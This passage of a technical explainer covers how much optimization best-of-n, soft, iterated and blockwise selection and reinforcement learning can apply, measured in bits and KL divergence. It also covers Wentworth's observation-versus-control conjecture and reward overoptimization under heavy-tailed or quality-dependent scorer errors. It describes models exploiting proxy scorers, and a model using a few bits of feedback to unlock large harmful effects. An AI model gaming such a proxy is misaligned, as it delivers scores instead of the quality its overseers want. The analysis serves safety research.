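OpenAI's 2022 post compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on this scale. In reinforcement learning, true quality typically began to fall at around 10 nats, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 drafts to reach that divergence. The figure describes the reward models of that period, and OpenAI expected better ones to allow much larger divergences, so 10 nats is not a general safety threshold.

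The post also cautioned that "not all nats are equal". OpenAI found that best-of-n gained more per nat than reinforcement learning at small KL budgets, but reinforcement learning needed less computation to reach large divergences. The same number of nats can also allow very different probabilities for a rare event. At 10 nats, best-of-60,000 can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 6%, but training held to 10 nats by a KL penalty can raise it to as much as 76%.

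Two ways of selecting drafts can have the same KL divergence from the base model but different effects. Instead of fixing n in advance, an operator could redraw until a draft reaches a threshold score. If a fraction w of the base model's drafts reach the threshold, the KL divergence is ln(1/w), and the accepted draft beats a random base draft with probability 1 − w/2, according to the scorer. For best-of-n this win rate is at most n/(n + 1), because a random base draft has one chance in n + 1 of beating all n drafts. At a KL divergence of 1.84 nats, best-of-16 wins 94% of the time and redrawing wins 92%. But redrawing makes no output more than 6.3 times as likely as it was under the base model, while the limit for best-of-16 is 16 times. Which method is safer at this divergence therefore depends on whether one cares about the average score or about rare outputs.

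Redrawing also has no fixed cap, since a stricter threshold means more attempts, but the drift can be estimated from the number of attempts. Beirami and colleagues prove that if the M-th draft is the first accepted, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M−1) equals the KL divergence on average. An acceptance on the tenth attempt gives an estimate of 2.8 nats.

A KL limit restricts how far the average proxy score can rise. Mroueh shows that if high scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average can rise by at most σ√(2 × KL). For 64 drafts this ceiling is 2.5σ, and normally distributed scores rise by about 2.3σ. Doubling the ceiling requires four times the KL divergence, which for best-of-n means about 890,000 drafts. No optimization method can get around this square root, because it depends only on the spread of scores that the base model produces.

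### Softer selection

Ordinary best-of-n always keeps the top-scoring draft, even when the differences in score are small and may be errors. *Soft best-of-n* instead picks a draft at random, favouring those with higher scores. The probability of picking a draft with score r is proportional to e^(βr), so a larger β favours high scores more strongly. (This β works in the opposite direction to the coefficient in the training penalty, where a larger value means less drift.) At β = 0 every draft is equally likely, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

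Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the drift when scores are expressed as percentiles between 0 and 1:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\;\le\;\ln\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-\beta}}.$$

The fraction also caps the probability ratio. A draft's chance of selection is highest when it scores 1 and all the others score 0, and N times that chance is the fraction in the formula. The bound stays below β however many drafts the operator draws, so drawing more drafts can't cause unlimited drift, as it can with ordinary best-of-n. As β grows, the bound approaches ln N, which is up to one nat above the ordinary formula. In experiments with a weak reward model, Aminian and colleagues found that softer selection also reduced overoptimization.

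With unlimited drafts, soft best-of-n multiplies each output's base probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. This *tilted distribution* is the exact optimum for training with a KL penalty, since it has the highest average score of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the KL divergence between soft best-of-n and the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

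A bound that depends only on N and β can be very loose because it doesn't account for how scores are distributed. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that soft best-of-n is never further from the base model than the tilted distribution is, for any number of drafts. With evenly spread percentile scores and β = 2, the tilted distribution is only 0.15 nats from the base model, while the bound from Aminian and colleagues for 64 drafts is 1.9 nats.

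The tilted distribution's divergence is usually unknown, so Phan and colleagues also give a bound that an operator can measure. It is ln N minus the entropy of the selection probabilities, averaged over batches of N drafts. If the four drafts in a batch have selection probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats, and ln 4 minus the entropy is 0.45 nats, or 0.64 bits. Specifying the chosen draft takes two bits, but only 0.64 of them come from the scores, and the rest come from the random draw. The bound is never below the true drift, and it exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by less than ln 2. In their tests, 16 batches were enough for a reliable upper bound.

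They apply the same result to data compression, where it gives something close to a converse of the selection lemma. Suppose two people share a list of random drafts. One of them knows the scorer and wants the other to have a draft that suits the scorer, so she sends its position in the list. If suitable drafts and the scorer have I bits of mutual information, the position's entropy is at most I + log₂(I + 2) + 5 bits. For 10 bits of mutual information, that is under 19. So b bits of selection can produce at most b bits of drift, and producing a given number of bits of drift takes only moderately more bits of selection.

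### More drafts or more rounds

Suppose the job applicant can generate 160 drafts. Keeping the best of a single batch of 160 allows log₂ 160, or about 7.3, bits of selection. The applicant could instead generate eight drafts, keep the best, and ask for eight revisions of it, continuing this way for 20 rounds in total. That also takes 160 drafts, but each round allows three bits, for a total of 60.

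The difference arises because the number of drafts enters through its logarithm, while the bits from successive rounds add up. A single batch offers 160 possible results. Twenty choices among eight offer 8²⁰, about a billion billion, although the model writes only the drafts along one of those paths. For a fixed number of drafts, small batches and many rounds therefore allow the most selection:

| Drafts per round | Rounds | Selection cap (bits) | KL cap (nats) |
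|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 1 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| 40 | 4 | 21.3 | 10.9 |
| 8 | 20 | 60 | 24.1 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 25.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 80 | 15.5 |

The last column sums the best-of-n formula over the rounds. The two caps no longer agree closely, because the shortfall of up to one nat occurs in every round. In 20 rounds of eight, the 60 bits of selection equal 41.6 nats, but the KL divergence cannot exceed 24.1 nats.

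Some tasks use most of the 60 bits. Suppose a letter has 20 paragraphs, each with eight equally likely versions, and only one combination gets the top score. A single draft has a one in 8²⁰ chance of matching it, and a batch of 160 drafts raises that chance about 160 times, which still leaves it negligible. If the applicant instead settles one paragraph per round, eight tries include the right version 66% of the time. All 20 come out right about once in 4,500 attempts, which makes the target about 2⁴⁸ times as likely as in a single draft. This works because the scorer can judge each paragraph separately and each round keeps the paragraphs already chosen. If the scorer could recognize only the complete letter, the first 19 choices would be no better than random.

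In a loop of revisions, the 60 bits again limit only drift from the blind run, in which the applicant keeps one of the eight drafts at random each round. If the previous winner competes with its eight revisions, each round has nine options and the total rises to 63 bits. Comments from the scorer also add to the total.

### Selecting block by block

Selection can also be repeated within a single draft. In *blockwise* best-of-n, the model writes n versions of the next few words, a scorer picks one, and the model continues from there. Picking every block at random would be the same as sampling normally from the base model, so the base model is again the starting distribution.

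Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL divergence is at most the best-of-n formula multiplied by the average number of blocks. The average is over the texts that selection produces, so a scorer that gives higher marks to long letters also raises the cap. The cap applies to any scorer that can mark unfinished text, however good or bad its marks are.

Consider a letter of 400 tokens and a choice of eight at each step. Choosing among whole letters, among 20-token blocks or among single tokens requires the model to write 3,200 tokens in every case. What changes is how often the scorer gets to choose:

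| Unit of selection | Choices | Selection cap (bits) | KL cap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole letter | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Block of 20 tokens | 20 | 60 | 24.1 |
| Single token | 400 | 1,200 | 482 |

The amount of text an operator pays to generate is therefore a poor guide to how much drift is possible. The real drift with single tokens would be far below the cap, for the same reason the formula fails on the capital of France. In the middle of a word or a stock phrase, the next token is often almost certain, so all eight versions are the same and selection has no effect. Blockwise selection is still much more efficient than choosing among complete texts. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally reaches a similar trade-off between score and KL divergence with about a tenth as many candidates per choice.

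## The view that a few bits can have an unlimited effect

A short message can cause a large change. If the cover-letter model can send email, the one-word reply "send" might lead it to submit the letter to 5,000 employers. On this view, the number of feedback bits is a poor measure of how much a loop can do. Whether that is right depends on how one measures the loop's effect.

### Optimization power

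In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed measuring optimization by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one that happened. The *optimization power* is the base-2 logarithm of one over this fraction. For example, achieving the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least as good.

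Counting outcomes treats them as equally likely, which makes little sense for letters, because most strings of text are gibberish. Yudkowsky allowed for unequal weights and interpreted the result as how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were optimizing for it. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) takes the weights from a default distribution P, which describes what would happen without the optimizer:

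$$\mathrm{OP}(x)=\log_2\frac{1}{P(\text{an outcome at least as good as }x)}.$$

If one base-model draft in 1,024 scores at least as high as the final letter, the final letter represents 10 bits of optimization power. The best of 64 drafts averages 6.8 bits. A single random draft averages 1.4 bits, because some drafts are good by luck.

An early commenter objected that the measure doesn't account for the number of trials, so ten bits count the same whether they came from a thousand random drafts or one well-planned draft. The measure also doesn't reflect how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to correct this by calculating the share of the default distribution's average benefit that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, with benefit measured upward from the worst outcome. But adding a terrible outcome to the list changes the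 result, even if that outcome never happens.

The choice of default matters more. Another commenter imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but counting possible worlds assigns vastly more optimization power to the first. If the default is instead a person who presses one of the buttons at random, the best world has a probability of one half, and choosing it takes one bit.

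### Wentworth's conjecture

The alignment researcher John Wentworth conjectured that a system that observes N more bits about its environment can perform at most N more bits of optimization. If this were true, the number of feedback bits would limit both what a loop can achieve and how much more likely it can make any given result.

Wentworth made the conjecture precise using four random variables. The system receives a goal G, a long string of random bits. It also makes an observation O, which is independent of G, and chooses an action A based on both. The outcome Y depends on A and O. The number of bits of optimization is the largest mutual information between G and Y that any way of choosing actions can achieve. This mutual information measures how much someone could learn about the goal from the outcome. A system that can bring about any of 1,024 results on request has 10 bits of optimization.

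This is a variant of *channel capacity*, the largest average number of bits that a sender can get through a noisy channel each time it is used. The system is the sender, and O is the noise. Wentworth asked how much the capacity increases when the sender, but not the receiver, can see the noise. With C for capacity, the conjecture is

$$C_{\text{sighted}}\;\le\;C_{\text{blind}}+N.$$

A simple example suggests that this might be right. The action and the observation are each a single bit, and the outcome is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ (the XOR function). The observed bit is a fair coin toss, so a system that cannot see it has no control over the outcome. If the system can see the bit, it can get a 0 by copying it or a 1 by choosing the opposite, so one bit of observation gives it exactly one bit of control.

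Wentworth then refuted the conjecture, building on attempts by a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. In one counterexample, the action is an n-bit number and the observation is again a coin toss. If the toss is 0, only even numbers get through, and if it is 1, only odd numbers do. Any other number produces an outcome of 0. With n = 100, a system that can't see the toss gets its number through half the time, so it conveys about 50 bits on average. A system that sees the toss uses the last bit to match it and always conveys the other 99, so one bit of observation adds about 49 bits of control.

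In a second, more extreme counterexample, a random 50-bit password guards a channel that can carry a million bits. The system's action is a million-bit message and a guess at the password, and the message gets through only if the guess is right. A blind system guesses right with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, so it conveys about a billionth of a bit on average. A system that has seen the password conveys all million bits. Fifty bits of observation thus add about a million bits of control, and a wider channel could make the gain arbitrarily large.

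### Why the counterexamples obey the cap

The password raises the average number of bits conveyed by a factor of 2⁵⁰, which is exactly the factor that the guessing argument allows for 50 bits. That argument limits how much likelier feedback can make each outcome. The same limit must therefore apply to the average of any quantity X that depends on the outcome and is never negative, such as money spent or emails sent:

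$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[X]\;\le\;2^{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{blind}}[X].$$

In the email example, if the applicant can answer only "send" or "wait", a blind run replaces the answer with a coin toss. It sends 5,000 letters half the time, or 2,500 on average. An applicant who always answers "send" doubles that average, which is the most one bit allows. The factor would still be two if the model had five million addresses. The cap limits how many times larger feedback can make a probability or an average, but it doesn't limit the absolute size of the effect.

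A blind system can also use guessing to gain control, which gives a corrected version of the conjecture. Suppose the observation has 2ᵇ possible values. The blind system guesses the value at random and then acts as the sighted system would. With probability 2⁻ᵇ the guess is right, and the outcome reveals as much about the goal as it would in the sighted case. Someone reading the outcome may not know whether the guess was right, but this uncertainty costs at most the entropy of one yes/no fact. Rearranging gives

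$$C_{\text{sighted}}\;\le\;2^{b}\,C_{\text{blind}}+b+1.44.$$

Here are the three examples, with the limits in bits:

| Example | Bits observed | Blind control | Sighted control | Limit by the conjecture | Limit by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Odd and even numbers | 1 | about 50 | 99 | about 51 | about 102 |
| Password | 50 | 0.0000000009 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 1,000,051 |

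The conjecture is nearly right when a blind system has no control, because the first term on the right-hand side is then zero. But if a blind system has even a billionth of a bit of control, observation can multiply it.

The conjecture is also nearly right under Yudkowsky's definition, provided that the default distribution is the blind run. By definition, a blind run reaches k bits of optimization power with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. With b bits of feedback, the real run therefore exceeds b + t bits with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. Its average is at most b + 1.44 bits, where 1.44 bits is the average for a single random draft, due to luck alone. Best-of-64 comes close to this limit, averaging 6.8 bits when the limit is 7.4.

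The password example counts as only 50 bits by this measure, because a blind system with the same goal would get its message through once in 2⁵⁰ attempts. The figure of a million bits comes from measuring how many different messages the system could have sent. Both numbers are correct, but only the first has a limit that depends on feedback alone.

If a model needs a 50-bit password to do damage and receives ten bits of feedback, its chance of getting in is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, however much damage it could then do. But if the model would do the damage half the time without feedback, a single bit can make the damage certain.

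### The baseline in control theory

The password example appears to contradict the theorem in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* that each bit a controller gathers allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. *Proof Explained* goes through the derivation and shows that the apparent contradiction is explained by the baseline against which the extra reduction is measured.

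1. Take all the cases in which the controller chooses some particular action. Within these cases, it behaves like an open-loop controller that always performs that action.
2. In these cases, entropy therefore falls by no more than the best open-loop controller could achieve. But the states that lead to one action can have a different distribution from the states as a whole, so the baseline must be the best open-loop result over every possible starting distribution.
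3. Averaging over the actions gives the same limit for an observer who knows which action the controller chose.
4. An observer who does not know the action starts with more uncertainty, by exactly the mutual information between the action and the starting state. This observer also ends with at least as much uncertainty. The total reduction is therefore at most the open-loop maximum plus the mutual information.

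The second step lets the baseline start from a state in which the password is already known. An open-loop controller can also open the lock from that state, so under the theorem, opening it is not a benefit of observation.

An example adapted from *Proof Explained* shows how much one bit of observation can matter. The environment is a 5-bit string, and the controller has to name it. If the controller is right, the string becomes 00000, and if it is wrong, a random other string replaces it. Only two starting strings are possible, and they are equally likely. A controller that sees which one is present reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind controller is right half the time, and the entropy rises from 1 bit to about 3.5. From the same starting point, the one bit of observation therefore makes a difference of about 3.5 bits. With million-bit strings, the difference would be about 500,000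 bits.

The theorem still holds, because an open-loop controller that starts with a known string can keep the entropy at zero, and the sighted controller improves on that change of zero bits by one bit. But someone deciding whether to give a system feedback wants to compare two runs from the same starting point, and the theorem does not limit the difference between those runs.

### Whether prior knowledge does the work

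One could object that the password is only a small part of what the system needs to know. A commenter compares this to stealing a rich player's account in an online game. The login details might contain 40 bits, but they are useless to someone who knows nothing about the game. If one counts everything the thief knows, the effect no longer looks large compared with the information needed to produce it.

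*One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) describes an imaginary world that consists of a single long string of bits. Its laws are reversible, as in microscopic physics, so they can move information but never erase it. This world can still contain locks. For example, a law might compare two bits and, if they match, swap the contents of two other regions. A system that knows the right bit can then control a region of any size. With some choices of basic operation, the lock also uses up bits that were previously set to known values, which dr s calls fuel.

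However, the system needs the addresses of the relevant bits. In a world of a trillion bits, each address takes 40 bits. In one version of the lock, swapping a single bit involves four addresses, so a list of instructions for swapping a million bits would take 160 million bits. This is far more than the million bits under control, which supports the objection. But the instructions are repetitive, so a short rule such as "swap these two regions, a million bits long" can replace the list and takes only about 180 bits. dr s concludes that there is no limit to how much optimization a single bit can make possible, provided the world is already set up to allow it.

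The amount of prior knowledge can also be calculated for a simple class of decision problems. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) considers an environment with n states and m actions, in which every possible set of dynamics is equally likely at first. The paper proves that a rule giving an optimal action for every state contains exactly n log m bits about the environment, for any goal that does not make all outcomes equally good. With 1,000 states and four actions, that is 2,000 bits, so an agent that acts optimally after ten bits of feedback must have got at least 1,990 bits from another source.

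The objection is therefore right about where the ability comes from, but it does not restore a limit based on feedback, because a language model already knows a great deal before the loop begins. The blind run has this knowledge too, so the blind probability already reflects it. Some commenters also doubted that locks are typical of the world, since most small actions do not have enormous results. But software contains many actual passwords, as well as commands that delete a database or send a message to everyone on a list.

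### The same dispute about training

A similar argument concerns how much a model can learn from reinforcement learning. Before this stage, *pre-training* teaches a language model to predict each token of a vast collection of text. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the information that the two kinds of training supply.

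With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, each next token provides at most about 16 bits of information. Accounting for how common each token is reduces this to about 11 bits, and a model that also uses the context gets perhaps 3 bits from each token for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning on tasks with a pass/fail check, the model may write many thousands of tokens for each pass or fail it receives.

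| Training signal | Maximum information per token |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, at the start | about 16 bits |
| Pre-training, for most of its length | about 3 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, 10,000 tokens per attempt | 0.0001 bits |
| Reinforcement learning, a million tokens per attempt | 0.000001 bits |

The 10,000-token figure is Ord's rough estimate for models such as OpenAI's o1, based partly on the 12,000 to 23,000 tokens that versions of DeepSeek-R1 used on competition mathematics. The million-token figure is for long software tasks, where information per unit of computation is around a million times lower than in pre-training.

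Ord suggests that this explains a difference in what models learn from the two methods. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects at once, so progress in one tends to accompany progress in others. Reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks it is trained on, as it did for programs that play Go, but Ord expects it to produce fewer gains elsewhere. Ord presents this as a hypothesis and lists several reasons for caution. The numbers are upper limits on what a model can learn, graded scores could supply more than one bit, and some bits are much more useful than others, since much of the text on the internet has little value.

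In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge replied that a few bits are enough if they bear directly on the task. Reinforcement learning can take a language model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly in a few hundred or a few thousand steps, and gains sometimes appear within ten. Millidge's explanation is that pre-training uses most of its bits to predict words that have nothing to do with success at the task, whereas every verdict concerns success. Millidge accepts Ord's count, and agrees that the gains are uneven and that reinforcement learning could not teach a model language from scratch. It works when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour.

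### How few bits are enough

The strongest evidence for Millidge's side comes from experiments that restrict how much a model can change. LoRA, a common training method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that the smallest standard version matched full training in reinforcement learning on mathematics. The training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the verdicts contained at most about 320,000 bits. This version of LoRA has about three million adjustable numbers. Even for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained on 5.3 million attempts, the verdicts contained at most 5.3 million bits.

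In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers, which fixed random matrices converted into changes throughout the network. Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model received up to 90,000 verdicts during training, but the 13 numbers took up only 26 bytes, so they could hold at most 208 bits of information from those verdicts. The choice among seven learning rates could have added up to three more bits.

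With the same 13 numbers, training the model to imitate worked solutions reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how easily the model can separate useful information from the rest. Worked solutions have no labels for the features that matter, so the model has to learn their wording along with their reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the useful features tend to occur in attempts that pass, while the effects of irrelevant ones cancel out over many attempts. The comparison is imperfect because the worked solutions came from elsewhere, while the reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts.

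The size of the improvement also depends on how the untrained model is tested. In a second set of experiments, Morris and colleagues cite a score of 88% for the same untrained model on the same problems, obtained with a different set-up. Some of the rise from 76% to 91% may therefore come from the model learning to present answers in the expected form. There was more room for improvement on harder problems. After training on difficult mathematics, the model with 13 trained numbers improved its average across six tests from 40% to 50%, compared with 55% for full training.

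Other results suggest that the base model was already close. Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters than Meta's Llama models, possibly because their pre-training included similar problems, and larger models needed fewer than smaller ones. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) links the sparse reward in reinforcement learning to changes that affect only small parts of a network. But in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, even random rewards sometimes raised accuracy, so rewards need not be the source of every gain.

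For the guessing argument, 208 bits is a large number. A random setting of the 26 bytes would match the trained one about once in 4 × 10⁶² attempts, so the cap allows training to make almost any behaviour certain. The restriction is more useful against memorization, because 208 bits cannot store the answers to thousands of unrelated problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compresses the changes in the same way, to as little as one number, to prove limits on how much a model's performance can depend on the particular problems it trained on.

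Ten steps of training can also supply more than a few bits. Each step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero included 512 attempts, and the verdict on each attempt carries at most one bit, so ten steps would supply up to 5,120 bits. They supply that much only if the model succeeds about half the time. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, it needs about 5,500 attempts to gain one bit. This is a good reason to expect reinforcement learning to depend on a capable base model.

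Millidge's comparison with imitation is less convincing. Training a model to imitate its own successful attempts generally works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it seems to provide information with every token. Because the model wrote those tokens itself, the only outside information is which attempts passed, at most one bit per attempt, as in reinforcement learning. The difference in results must have another cause, possibly that reinforcement learning usually makes failed attempts less likely, while imitation discards them.

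Ord's inference that few bits produce only narrow gains also has a gap. With b bits, training can choose among at most 2ᵇ different models, but those models can differ from the original on any number of tasks. A single bit could determine whether, in every subject, a model checks its work before answering. But teaching it 1,000 unrelated facts, each with 1,024 equally likely possibilities, would take 10,000 bits however efficient the training was. Few bits therefore rule out broad learning only when it consists of many separate things that the model does not already know. All six tests by Morris and colleagues were in mathematics, so they do not show how far the gains extend in practice.

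Millidge's argument also assumes that the reward measures exactly what the designers want. If it does not, the same few bits can move a model just as efficiently toward a high score on a proxy for what they want.

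## The view that the scorer's errors matter more than the amount of drift

Suppose a base model writes 64 cover letters and two graders each pick one. The first grader recognizes good letters, while the second gives the highest mark to the letter that copies the most phrases from the job advertisement. Each choice carries at most six bits of information, and if there are no ties, each produces the same drift of 3.17 nats from the base model. The first grader's choice will be better than a typical letter, but the second's may well be worse. A measure of drift cannot distinguish the two cases because it compares the probabilities of the letters, not their quality.

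### What a limit on drift does guarantee

Mroueh's ceiling on the rise in the average proxy score, σ√(2 × KL), follows from an inequality that holds for any score r and any positive number λ:

$$\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\mathbb{E}_P[r]\big)\;\le\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\mathbb{E}_P\!\left[e^{\lambda(r-\mathbb{E}_P[r])}\right].$$

The last term depends only on the base model and grows with the frequency of extreme scores. If extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the term is at most λ²σ²/2. Dividing by λ leaves KL/λ + λσ²/2 on the right. This sum is smallest when λ = √(2 × KL)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 × KL).

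The derivation also works if r is true quality instead of the proxy score, provided true quality also has few extremes. Best-of-64 can then raise or lower average quality by at most 2.5 standard deviations. The limit is 0.2 standard deviations at 0.02 nats, which might reassure an operator, but 4.5 at 10 nats, which is wide enough to allow a disastrous drop in quality.

A limit on the scorer's errors can also guarantee that true quality improves. If the score is never wrong by more than ε, true quality rises by at least the rise in the proxy score minus 2ε, however large the drift. With normally distributed scores and errors of at most half a standard deviation, best-of-64 improves true quality by at least 1.3 standard deviations. But a single letter that the grader scores far too high is enough to make ε large.

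### Rare but enormous errors

The square-root bound fails when the score has a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than exponentially as the value grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the average of such a score can rise by any amount with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

The proof moves a little probability onto very high scores. For example, a score that exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1, has a standard deviation of 0.87 points. For a large t, the change raises the probability of exceeding t to 10/t and scales down the probabilities of lower scores by the same factor.

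| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, before | After | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| 1 billion | 10⁻²⁷ | 1 in 100 million | 15 | 0.0000004 |

If the scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a rise of 15 points would require a divergence of 150 nats. Using 1,000/t instead of 10/t would make the rise 100 times as large, and a high enough threshold would still bring the divergence close to zero. If the enormous scores are errors, true quality barely changes, because 99,999 out of 100,000 letters in the second row are the same as before.

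The theorem shows that such a model exists, but training may not find it. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the drift would more likely both keep growing under an ordinary KL penalty. They worry more about training that holds the KL divergence at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. A model that has reached the target can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme. To stay at the target, it has to give up either some of the exploits or some ordinary quality, and giving up quality lowers the score less.

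Limiting the largest probability ratio does prevent this, because it also limits the factor by which the average of a non-negative score can grow. In the second row, the favoured letters become ten trillion times more likely, far more than ten bits of feedback or any practical number of drafts would allow.

### The same drift with two kinds of error

Heavy tails can still ruin best-of-n, though it takes more drafts. Suppose half of the base model's letters are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. The mark is the quality plus an error that is independent of the quality. One grader's errors are normally distributed, and the other's exceed t with probability 1/t³. Both sets of errors have a standard deviation of 0.87, so the graders are equally accurate by the usual measure. The drift is also the same for both graders, because it depends only on n.

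| Drafts (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of a good letter, normal errors | Chance of a good letter, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 76% | 82% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 90% | 78% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 95% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 98% | 59% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | over 99% | 51% |

With normal errors, an error above 3 is well over 100 times as common as one above 4. A bad letter needs an error one point larger than a good letter does to reach the same high mark, so the top mark almost always goes to a good letter. With heavy tails, an error above 100 is only 3% more common than one above 101. Once the winning marks are that high, one point of quality makes almost no difference, and the winner is chosen almost at random.

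The heavy-tailed grader is the better of the two at four drafts because most of its errors are small, so a test on a few drafts would favour the grader that fails when there are many. At a million drafts, the heavy-tailed grader's average winning mark is about 134 points above the base model's average, while the square-root ceiling for the other grader is 5.1.

Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns for an operator who accepts any output above a threshold score and keeps raising the threshold. Both proofs assume that the scorer's errors are independent of quality. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, average quality returns to the base model's level. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

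Capping the score removes the heavy tail, but it can also remove real differences between outcomes. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers cap the reward, the agent has no incentive to pursue enormous gains or avoid enormous losses.

### Errors that depend on quality

Heavy tails may not be the main problem in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normal. A search for strings with misleadingly high scores found one that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But the string was so improbable that a model producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats, and its average score would be only 0.02 higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible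 strings, so it could have missed worse ones.

Reward models with light tails still suffer from overoptimization, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this is because their errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. The grader judges very good and very bad letters exactly, but it is noisy for letters within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, and in the noisy range they are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The highest marks go mostly to mediocre letters with large positive errors, because these are more common than letters good enough to deserve such marks. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the letters that pass approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, and never exceeds it. (The paper gives the limit as zero, but the better letters in the noisy range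 are still more likely to get high marks.) If the noisy range covered only bad letters, strict selection would make the result worse than an unselected draft.

The size of the average error therefore does not settle how many drafts to use. What matters is how true quality varies with the score, especially near the top. Let q(v) be the average true quality of drafts at percentile v of the proxy score. The average quality of the best of n drafts is then

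$$f(n)=\int_0^1 n v^{n-1}\,q(v)\,dv.$$

Suppose q(v) = v − v⁹⁹, so that quality follows the mark closely for most letters but drops to zero at the highest mark. The highest-marked of n drafts then has an average quality of n/(n+1) − n/(n+99). This is 0.49 for a single draft, 0.82 for ten, 0.49 for 100 and 0.09 for 1,000. Average quality peaks at ten drafts, where the drift is 1.4 nats.

Khalaf and colleagues give a theorem that limits this curve to four shapes. As n grows, average quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. They state the theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. Suppose that, ranked by score, the bottom half of letters are worthless and those from the 50th to the 99th percentile are good. Letters above that are stuffed with keywords and worthless, except for the top 0.01%, which are good. The chance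 of getting a good letter rises from 49% with one draft to 90% with ten, falls to 10% with 1,000, and rises again to nearly 100% with 100,000. The theorem does hold when q changes direction at most once as the score rises.

Their method for choosing n, HedgeTune, relies on average quality having a single peak as n increases. It takes a sample of drafts with both proxy scores and true scores, estimates how average quality changes with n, and finds the n at which the change is zero. The same sample gives the whole curve, so the operator does not need to run best-of-n separately for each n. The method can also set how strongly soft best-of-n favours high scores. It needs enough true scores near the top of the proxy scale, where drafts are rare and the scorer's errors matter most.

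### Coverage and the right number of drafts

Without such a sample, an operator may know only the scorer's average error on ordinary drafts. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good an output any method can then guarantee. They compare the result with a hypothetical better model, π*, and find that the answer depends on *coverage*, or how much probability the base model π already gives to the better model's outputs. They measure it with the coefficient

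$$C=\sum_y \pi^*(y)\,\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)},$$

which is the average probability ratio over the better model's outputs. A small C means good coverage. If the better model picks at random from the best 1% of the base model's letters, C is 100.

Let ε² be the scorer's average squared error over the base model's outputs. Huang and colleagues show that for any method of choosing outputs, and any C of at least 16 that the base model allows, there is a case in which the method falls short of the better model by at least ¼√(Cε²). The average error can be small even if the scorer is badly wrong about the few outputs that matter. With C = 100 and ε = 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.1, and drawing more outputs cannot remove it.

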